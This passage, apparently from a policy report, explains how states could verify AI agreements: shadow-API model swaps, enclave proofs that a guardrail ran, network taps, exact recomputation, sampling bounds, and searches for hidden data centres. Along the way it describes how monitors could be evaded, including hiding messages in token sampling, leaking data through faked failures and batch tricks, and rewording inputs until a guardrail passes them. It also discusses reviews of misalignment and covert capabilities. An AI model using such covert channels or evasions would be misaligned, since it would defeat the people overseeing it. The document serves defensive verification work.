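In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. They checked 24 advertised models across three of these services by comparing the answers with "fingerprints" of known models. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The fingerprinting method is probabilistic,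 so a failure doesn't prove fraud, and a reseller that passes could still switch models the next day.

A provider that switches models for only a few requests is harder to catch. If it switched for 2% of them, an auditor who sent 50 questions would expect only one answer from the wrong model. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this the hard case, and adds that an honest provider can appear to have switched models. Providers choose their own hidden instructions, software and degree of randomness, which all affect the answers, and they usually don't document these choices.

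The auditor in *API-TAIL* also needs a copy of the advertised model to compare with. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the verification researcher Naci Cankaya notes that a tool for checking services that offer the open Kimi models needs one too. A rival won't hand over its weights, so the verifier would have only the model's answers to examine. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that audits of this kind are often not robust against realistic model substitution.

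These methods give the auditor only a customer's access. A state that broke the cyber-attack agreement would probably give the public the certified model and keep a stronger one for its own hackers. An inspector could query the public service a million times, correctly confirm that it runs the certified model, and still not detect the stronger one.

### Restraints outside the weights

A model with the right weights can still behave very differently depending on the software around it. A guardrail is a separate program or model that screens an AI system's inputs, actions or outputs. A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation, such as an instruction to refuse certain requests. Permissions determine which tools the model may use and whether it can open a network connection. An operator can change any of these in minutes, and the hash of the weights will still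 match the certificate.

These surroundings affect a model's abilities as well as its permissions. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a modest model can become a powerful agent when software gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The paper reviews twenty ways to govern models in use and finds that the technology for fifteen of them, including output filters, tool permissions and limits on how fast a customer can send requests, is already on the market. But it rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

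A certificate should therefore cover the whole configuration, with hashes of the weights, the guardrail, the system prompt and the list of permitted tools. The verifier also needs a way to check that the prover is using that configuration. Enclaves could help by signing the model's answers, but companies don't yet offer this to ordinary customers. Ansari found that Google and Amazon sell enclaves but don't provide enclave-signed answers through their main model services, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such option.

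### Proving that a guardrail ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves to a user that a particular guardrail screened a particular answer. The guardrail's code is public, but the developer's agent stays private.

A public program contains the guardrail and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. The enclave hashes this program as it loads, and the developer adds the private agent afterwards. When the agent answers a user, the enclave signs a document containing two hashes, one of the public program and one of the user's message together with the answer. The user computes both hashes independently. If they match those in the document and the signature is valid, the user knows that the answer came through the guardrail, without learning how the agent works.

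Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use software tools and reply to people on Telegram. Inside the enclave, the guardrails and the agent took 25% to 38% longer. Signing added about a tenth of a second. The enclave's server cost about 18 times as much as a typical server, but still only 19 cents an hour.

The researchers then simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times. The user's checks caught all 210 changes. Hashes and signatures exist to catch exactly these changes, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed. The researchers did not simulate an attack on the enclave itself.

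The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it ran. Llama Guard 3, an open content filter, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe content. The signature would be just as valid for the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer could also evade the guardrail deliberately, because anyone with the public code can try different wordings until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that has valid proof and still misleads its users. They warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

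In the prototype, the agent's model and Llama Guard both ran on outside services, which the program in the enclave contacted over the internet. The signed document can establish which service the program was written to call, but not which model that service used to answer. Putting both models in the enclave would close this gap. The private agent might also contain code that gets around the guardrail from inside, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to text instructions.

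Even if the guardrail were perfect, the verifier's main problem would remain, because each signed document covers only one answer and the prover decides which answers get one. A state could attach valid proof to every public conversation while its hackers used a second copy of the model with no guardrail and never asked for proof. To rule this out, the verifier needs a record of all requests, including those the prover would leave out.

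### Recording all the traffic

The system overview from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes such a record. Cankaya wrote the overview as a working draft, and nobody has built the system.

As in the design for proving training, the verifier would install network taps. Here they would go on every cable between a group of AI computers and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, which commit the prover to the contents without revealing them. The prover would keep the original data and a log matching each hash to its request and answer.

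Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must send the matching data to a sealed room inside its data centre. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, run the declared model on the recorded request, and compare the result with the recorded answer. If the prover used a different model, the two should differ. The computers could also rerun the declared guardrail to see whether it would have blocked the answer. Finally, they screen the request and answer for forbidden uses, and only a verdict leaves the room.

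If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the recomputed answer differs from the record, the prover may have lied about the model, or the equipment may have malfunctioned.

The verifier can also rescreen old records with better software, so a state that disguised an attack well enough to pass the first screening would still risk being caught later.

The taps should be affordable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the upfront cost of monitoring traffic to and from the outside world at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep records for regulators. The design also works with existing AI chips, so the two states wouldn't have to wait years for new ones.

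### How each side can rely on its own devices

The taps belong to the verifier but read all of the prover's traffic, so the prover has to be sure that they pass on only hashes. A tap that both sides trusted would solve this, but according to MIRI, researchers have spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and have not managed anything more complex than extremely simple chips. The design instead lets each side use its own devices to check the other's.

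It does this with optical splitters, which copy a light signal onto two fibres. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together. It has no electronics that could hide a backdoor, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. A splitter on the cable that carries the hashes gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover hashes its own record of the traffic and checks that the results match the hashes the verifier received.

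A rigged tap could still hide information in the timing or wavelength of the light. The prover therefore receives the hashes first and resends them as new pulses with its own timing. The prover could alter the hashes in the process, so a second splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the hashes it originally sent.

The prover could also hide messages in ordinary traffic, because the sender of a data packet can freely choose some of the numbers in its header. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that overwrites these numbers with random ones and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. If one side chose the random numbers, it could use them to send messages, so both sides contribute. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device writes 0 where the bits match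 and 1 where they differ. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each has to commit before seeing the other's number.

The sealed room would contain at least three sets of computers from separate supply chains: one trusted by the prover, one trusted by the verifier and one from a third party. Every set would run the same computation, and a verdict would leave the room only if the results agreed. A backdoor in one set could therefore block a verdict but couldn't falsify one. The verifier could still rig its computers to fail as a way of signaling a single bit of information, so the two states would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

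Each side also needs fast chips for the recomputation, but may not fully trust any that are fast enough. MIRI proposes having a simple, trusted device supervise an untrusted GPU. The device gives the GPU the request but withholds the recorded answer, so a GPU with a backdoor can't just copy it. The device then compares the GPU's answer with the recorded one.

### Why the recomputation has to be exact

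As with replays of training, an honest recomputation can differ slightly from the original because GPUs may add and round numbers in a different order. If the verifier accepts small differences, a prover could hide a message in the model's output by steering its random choice of tokens, as long as each choice was close enough to pass.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that this method could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits a second. A prover who controlled all the outputs could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

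Cankaya shows in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that most of the variation isn't random. A GPU usually processes several requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects which routine the software uses, and therefore the order of the additions. The content of the other requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests. Repeated runs matched to the last bit if they used the same weights, type of GPU, software and batch size, and divided the model among the GPUs in the same way. The exceptions came from a few routines that add partial sums in whatever order they arrive.

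A prover would have to avoid those routines and record one whole number, the batch size, at every step. The other details rarely change while a model is in service.

The verifier may not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several types of NVIDIA GPU round their sums. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate numbers. So far the program only covers running dense models on NVIDIA chips, not training them. Cankaya got identical results from repeated runs of several mixture-of-experts models on real GPUs, and expects the program can be extended to them.

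Exact rounding can also expose hidden work. If a state slipped an undeclared attack request into a batch of declared ones, the larger batch would often change the rounding in the declared results. But batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect when models read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek designed the software for its V4 model so that batch size never affects the result. This makes recomputation simpler, but an extra request would leave no trace in the rounding. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on batch size.

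### What a clean sample shows

Recomputing every request would take about as much computing as the original service, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of all requests break the rules. A randomly chosen request is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The verifier can find the share that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

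(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true share were higher, the sample would have had more than a 95% chance of including at least one violation. For a large sample of *n* checks, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean checks the bound is 0.99%, and with 3,000 it is 0.10%.

The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks give the same bound for a small company as for a whole country. More traffic therefore doesn't require more checks, but it does let a cheat hide more requests.

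MIRI considers a case in which 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day. It uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of the sealed room and assumes the speed of zkLLM, which takes 803 seconds to prove one request to a model with 13 billion parameters. A hundred GPUs, or 0.05% of the total, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them were clean, the bound would be about 0.028%, which is still nearly five million requests a day.

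There are several ways to lower the bound. The table applies the same formula to each, still with 100 GPUs doing the checking.

| Method | Clean checks | Upper bound | Requests a day that could still break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM proofs for one day | 11,000 | 0.028% | Nearly 5 million |
| zkLLM proofs for 30 days | 330,000 | 0.0009% | About 150,000 |
| Proofs at FlashProve's speed for one day | 900,000 | 0.0003% | About 55,000 |
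| Recomputation at normal speed for one day | 8.5 million | 0.00004% | About 6,000 |

The second row applies only to cheating that continues all month. The third row assumes requests of about 1,000 tokens, and FlashProve checks only one token of each answer by default. The last row assumes that the sealed room can recompute requests as fast as the data centre first answered them. Each of the room's three sets of computers would need its own 100 GPUs. The sealed room would be much harder to guard than a proof, but it could check far more requests with the same amount of computing.

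A bound of 0.028% is good enough for rules that a state would have to break on a large scale to benefit. For example, the agreement might require the state to serve the public only the certified model, or to run the guardrail on public traffic. Breaking either rule for one request in 3,600 would gain the state very little.

The same bound is far too loose for a ban on cyber-attacks. If requests average 2,000 tokens, five million a day would be enough for nearly 50,000 of the long attack tasks in the test. Even the 6,000 requests in the last row would be enough for 60. A single operation is harder to catch. If a state used 50,000 requests for one attack, a day's sample of 11,000 would have only about a 3% chance of including any of them. By MIRI's rule, a covert adversary is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At 3%, that loss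 would have to be more than 30 times the expected gain.

These figures also assume that a check always recognises a violation. Recomputation can show whether the certified model wrote an answer, but a person or program must still judge whether the answer was part of an attack. MIRI suggests using AI inspectors, and considers forbidden use of a permitted model the hardest violation to detect. If the screening software recognised 54% of violations, as Llama Guard did with unsafe content, 11,000 clean checks would lower the bound only to about 0.05%. If it also wrongly flagged 11% of innocent requests, it would raise about 1,200 false alarms a day.

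### Leaks, hidden work and false alarms

A prover could try to bypass the taps by sending information through radio signals, sound or the building's power lines. Sensors, filters and jammers can slow these leaks, but probably can't stop them completely. MIRI aims to keep the leaks below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, so this target would stop a state from smuggling out a new model. But a working exploit might be only 10 kilobytes, which could leak in 80 seconds.

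Information can also leak through the taps. A prover could cut an answer short, blame a hardware fault, and convey up to 13 bits by its choice of where to stop. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would normally have about 96 hardware failures a day, enough to leak only about one kilobit a day. To send much more, a prover would have to fake a suspicious number of failures. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system that measures how well a permitted computation predicts each token of the output, since better predictions leave less room for a hidden message.

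The taps don't record work whose results stay inside the building. MIRI suggests that the verifier also fill the computers' memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. A computer that had deleted some of the data to make room for another model would answer late, because it would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Filling the main memory takes tens of minutes, so the verifier couldn't do this continuously.

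*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method that sends GPUs puzzles and times the answers. A GPU that is busy with other work tends to answer late. The researchers describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs. Neither method would help with a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

As with training records, an innocent fault can be hard to tell from cheating. Suppose one recomputation in 100,000 fails because a cosmic ray flips a bit or the checking software has a bug. With 11,000 checks a day, the verifier would see a mismatch about every nine days. Even one unexplained mismatch raises the upper bound from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*. MIRI wants developers to test the system and learn what its usual faults look like before states rely on it.

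A state could also build a copy of the whole system and secretly practise defeating it. MIRI replies that an attacker would have to get past every layer of defence on every attempt. The attacker would also have to make the verifier's taps produce false hashes that passed later checks, because the verifier would notice missing hashes if the taps were disabled.

Nobody yet knows whether this reply is right. MIRI's overview is at version 0.2, and Cankaya published it partly to have experts point out its mistakes. Cankaya also wrote or co-wrote the main papers on the taps and on exact recomputation, so the design has had little independent testing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that a software simulation of the tap device handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have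 built hardware that cleans packet headers at full speed, and the paper estimates that a small team could build a demonstration in only a few months.

About 40 people attended what Cankaya describes as the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. The participants concluded that mainland China had essentially no research community on the subject. This is a serious problem for a design in which each state must supply taps, computers and checking software that it trusts.

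## Allow for undeclared systems and reach a decision

Every check so far begins with a model, training run or data centre that the prover has declared. Even the strongest proof about a declared model applies only to that model, so it cannot rule out a hidden one.

The verifier can't search every building in a rival country, so it has to look for the chips and electricity a hidden model needs, and for the people who know about it.

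### Searching for hidden computers

The search could begin with chip accounting, which compares the chips a state has acquired with the chips it can account for. Suppose factory and customs records indicate that a state has acquired a million advanced AI chips. Inspectors count 960,000 at declared sites, and the state documents that it scrapped another 25,000. That leaves 15,000 unexplained. If the records are accurate only to within 3%, or 30,000 chips, the gap may be a record-keeping error. But 15,000 chips comparable to NVIDIA's H100 could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for possible systemic risk, in about three weeks.

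*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US and China lead a coalition to halt the most advanced AI development. The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites, and would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size would take 16 H100s about five years, so the chip cap looks well chosen for stopping secret training from scratch.

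It would do much less to stop secret use. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. A state could train a model openly, submit it for testing, then retrain a copy for attacks and run it on hardware small enough to fall below the cap. The 16 chips would draw roughly 20 kilowatts, less than a typical supermarket. In 18 days they could also do 10²² operations of retraining, the level at which Scher and colleagues would start to require monitoring.

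Larger sites are easier to find. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect secret data centres and training runs. The five in the table don't need the suspected state's permission.

| Evidence | What it might reveal | How a state could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including infrared | Cooling units, deliveries of equipment and waste heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
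| Electricity use | A site that draws more power than its stated purpose explains | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | More chip imports than the declared sites need | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | A secret project and its purpose | Keep the team small and restrict its contacts |

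Governments already use most of these methods for other purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, uses satellite images to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

Whistleblowers are the most likely of the five to reveal what a hidden model can do, but they take the greatest personal risk. The US pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three who reported Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A state that hides a military project could treat whistleblowing as treason. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors interview employees regularly, because a state might otherwise stop employees from contacting inspectors.

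Inspections need the rival's consent. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the output of chip factories and interview developers' staff. For undeclared sites, the agreement would need challenge inspections, in which one side names a place and the other must admit inspectors at very short notice, because 16 chips fit in two servers, which a cheat could remove in a van.

Combining the methods helps only if they don't all fail together. If the five methods were independent and each had a 20% chance of finding a site, there would be a 67% chance that at least one found it. But a state that put older, home-made chips inside a power plant would defeat several methods at once. If all five failed in the same cases, the combined chance would still be only 20%.

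### What is feasible, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) assesses which agreements states could verify at the time and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In July 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
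| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the cyber-attack agreement belongs in the second row. The optimism in that row depends on monitoring devices outside the AI chips, such as network taps, and on a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Harack and colleagues think that states might design and install the devices within months, whereas new security features on the chips would take years. They also assume difficult conditions, such as developers being able to split training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They give satellites and intelligence a supporting role, because these can expose an incomplete declaration but can't reliably show what a rival's data centre is computing.

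The five years matter only if someone does the work. Harack and colleagues warn that without political will, AI computing will remain largely unverifiable. Seventeen months after their report, MIRI's design for the network taps is still a draft, and nobody has built them.

They also consider robust agreements on creating cyberweapons infeasible, because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. An agreement about AI models should be somewhat easier to verify, since training a large model takes a data centre. But Harack and colleagues add that states often can't tell who is attacking them, so a verifier can't count on catching a hidden model when its owner uses it.

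Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to verify yet. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence. This argument is about companies and loss of control, and it has less force against a claim precise enough to check, such as "under 20% on these tasks after this training". But it is a good reason to leave promises like "our models are safe" out of a treaty.

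### How far a pass should move the verifier

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and that an honest state passes the inspection 95% of the time while a cheat passes 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 such states, 800 would be honest and 200 would be cheats. Of these, 760 honest states and 80 cheats would pass, so the chance that a passing state is cheating is 80 in 840, or about 9.5%.

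A second, independent inspection would pass 722 of those honest states and 32 of those cheats, which lowers the chance to about 4.2%. But if both inspections use written quizzes and the cheats' models hide only their skill with tools, the second inspection would miss the same cheats as the first. The same 80 cheats and 760 honest states would pass again, and the chance would stay at 9.5%.

Tests of a declared model can't detect an undeclared one. Suppose a third of the cheats, about 67 of the 200, keep a hidden model and submit an innocent one. They pass as often as honest states do. The other 133 tamper with the declared model and pass only 12.5% of the time, so the overall pass rate for cheats is still 40%. Repeated independent tests would eventually catch nearly all of these 133, but would never change the ratio of 67 hidden-model cheats to 800 honest states. However many tests the rival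 passes, the chance that it is cheating can't fall below 7.7%.

Only the search for hidden computers can lower the chance of cheating further. If a year of searching had a 60% chance of finding a hidden site and never led to a false accusation, a year without a discovery would reduce the 67 to about 27 and the chance of cheating to about 3.2%.

Whether 3.2% is low enough depends on how much the verifier would lose from each mistake. Suppose it would lose 100 units by trusting a cheat and 10 by walking away from an honest partner. Trust is then the better choice if the chance of cheating is below 10 in 110, or 9.1%. One pass would leave the chance just above that limit, and several independent passes would bring it low enough. If the verifier would lose 200 units by trusting a cheat, the limit would fall to 4.8%, and no amount of testing the declared model would be enough.

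All these results depend on the starting figure, which is a political judgement. An official who began by putting the chance of cheating at 50% would still put it at 30% after one pass. Two officials can therefore accept the same evidence and disagree about the treaty.

### When the risk of exposure deters cheating

The verifier can also ask whether cheating would be worthwhile for its rival. By MIRI's rule, a covert adversary should comply when:

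chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating

Suppose a state expects a secret attack model to bring it advantages worth $10 billion, but exposure would cost it $40 billion in sanctions and lost trade. If it tampered with its declared model, with a 60% chance of getting caught, the expected cost would be $24 billion, so it should comply. If it hid a second model, with only a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected cost would be $8 billion, so it should cheat. The verifier could deter this by raising the chance of detection above 25%, or by persuading allies to join in sanctions that raised the cost of exposure above $50 billion.

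Deterrence depends on the adversary's estimate of its chance of being caught, so a detection method it doesn't know about won't deter it. Detection also has to lead to exposure. If an intelligence agency would find the hidden model 30% of the time, but would make only half of those findings public for fear of revealing a source, the chance of exposure is 15%.

Even certain detection won't deter a party that would gain more from breaching the agreement than it would lose by being caught. This could happen if one undetected breach were decisive, for example if it disabled the verifier's power grid and military communications on the first day of a war. The verifier would have to catch the breach before the model was ready, or make it less decisive by strengthening its own networks. If it could do neither, it shouldn't rely on the agreement for its safety.

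### When a failure may be a fault

With the same pass rates, one failed inspection raises the probability that a state is cheating from 20% to 75%. This justifies suspicion, but there is still a 25% chance that the state is honest. Over 50 inspections, an honest state would have a 92% chance of failing at least once, so an agreement that ended at the first failure wouldn't last long.

The two states should therefore measure the error rates together beforehand, on models and machines whose condition they know, and write the results into the agreement. At a 5% error rate, an honest state would fail two or three of 50 inspections on average and would have only about a 1% chance of failing seven or more. Seven failures could trigger a formal accusation. Fewer failures would still need an explanation, because otherwise a cheating state could fail up to six inspections without consequence.

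The easiest response to a failed test is to test again. After one failure, one clean retest lowers the chance of cheating to 56%, a second to 35% and a third to 18%, slightly below its starting value. These figures assume that the retests are independent. A faulty machine would make an honest state fail every time, so the retests should use different machines, with new questions and the weights the state originally committed to.

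If the retests don't settle the matter, the prover should disclose more in stages. It could first release the error logs from around the time of the failure. Next, it could submit the full disputed record to a sealed room, where computers would report only whether the record matched its commitment. Finally, inspectors from both sides could examine the machine, which they should have sealed as soon as the failure occurred. Harack and colleagues leave open whether automated checks would be enough or people should step in when the signals are ambiguous. Rivals would probably insist that people carry out the last stage.

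Each stage reveals more, so a dishonest verifier might fake a failure in order to learn the prover's secrets. The agreement could limit the number of full disclosures each year and let the prover examine the verifier's equipment too.

The procedure should end by a fixed date in attribution, a finding of what caused the failure and who was responsible. The cause might be a fault in either side's equipment or a deliberate act by either side. Refusing access or losing the relevant records should count as a breach, because otherwise a side that cheated could do either to avoid being found responsible. Some failures will remain unexplained, and the agreement should cap how many it tolerates. A joint panel may well split along national lines, in which case each side could publish its own finding from the same evidence.

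Suspected hidden sites need a similar procedure. If a satellite detects unexplained heat from a warehouse, the verifier can ask about it, check the answer against power and customs records, and then demand a challenge inspection. If inspectors find undeclared chips, the verifier also has to determine whether the government knew about them or a company had hidden them from everyone. A government that opened the site the same day and prosecuted the owner would give its rival some reason to stay in the agreement.

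### An outsider's verdict on Anthropic

Outside evaluators already have to judge developers' claims on incomplete evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The report supported this partly by claiming that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

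Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company withheld from the public. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions stayed the same.

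Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capabilities will become a weaker reason as the models improve. The withheld examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version could easily have been too confident in the monitoring.

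Jurkovic and colleagues could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A finding of low risk from such methods is therefore only weak evidence.

METR has since had much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and even people who had seen the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. METR's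 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

A rival state would have less information. Anthropic said its redactions protected information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and a rival state is likely to have such developers. The state couldn't expect desks in the company's offices either. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators like METR not to lie, but a Chinese official has little reason to trust an American organisation that vouches for an American company.

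A rival would also find it harder to notice mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR had non-public material as well as the report, and found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A rival could gather similar evidence about a model on public sale, but not about one that a military kept to itself.

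An intelligence service would give the rival one advantage over METR. METR reviews the risks a company describes, while spies and satellites might find a model that the company or its government never mentioned.
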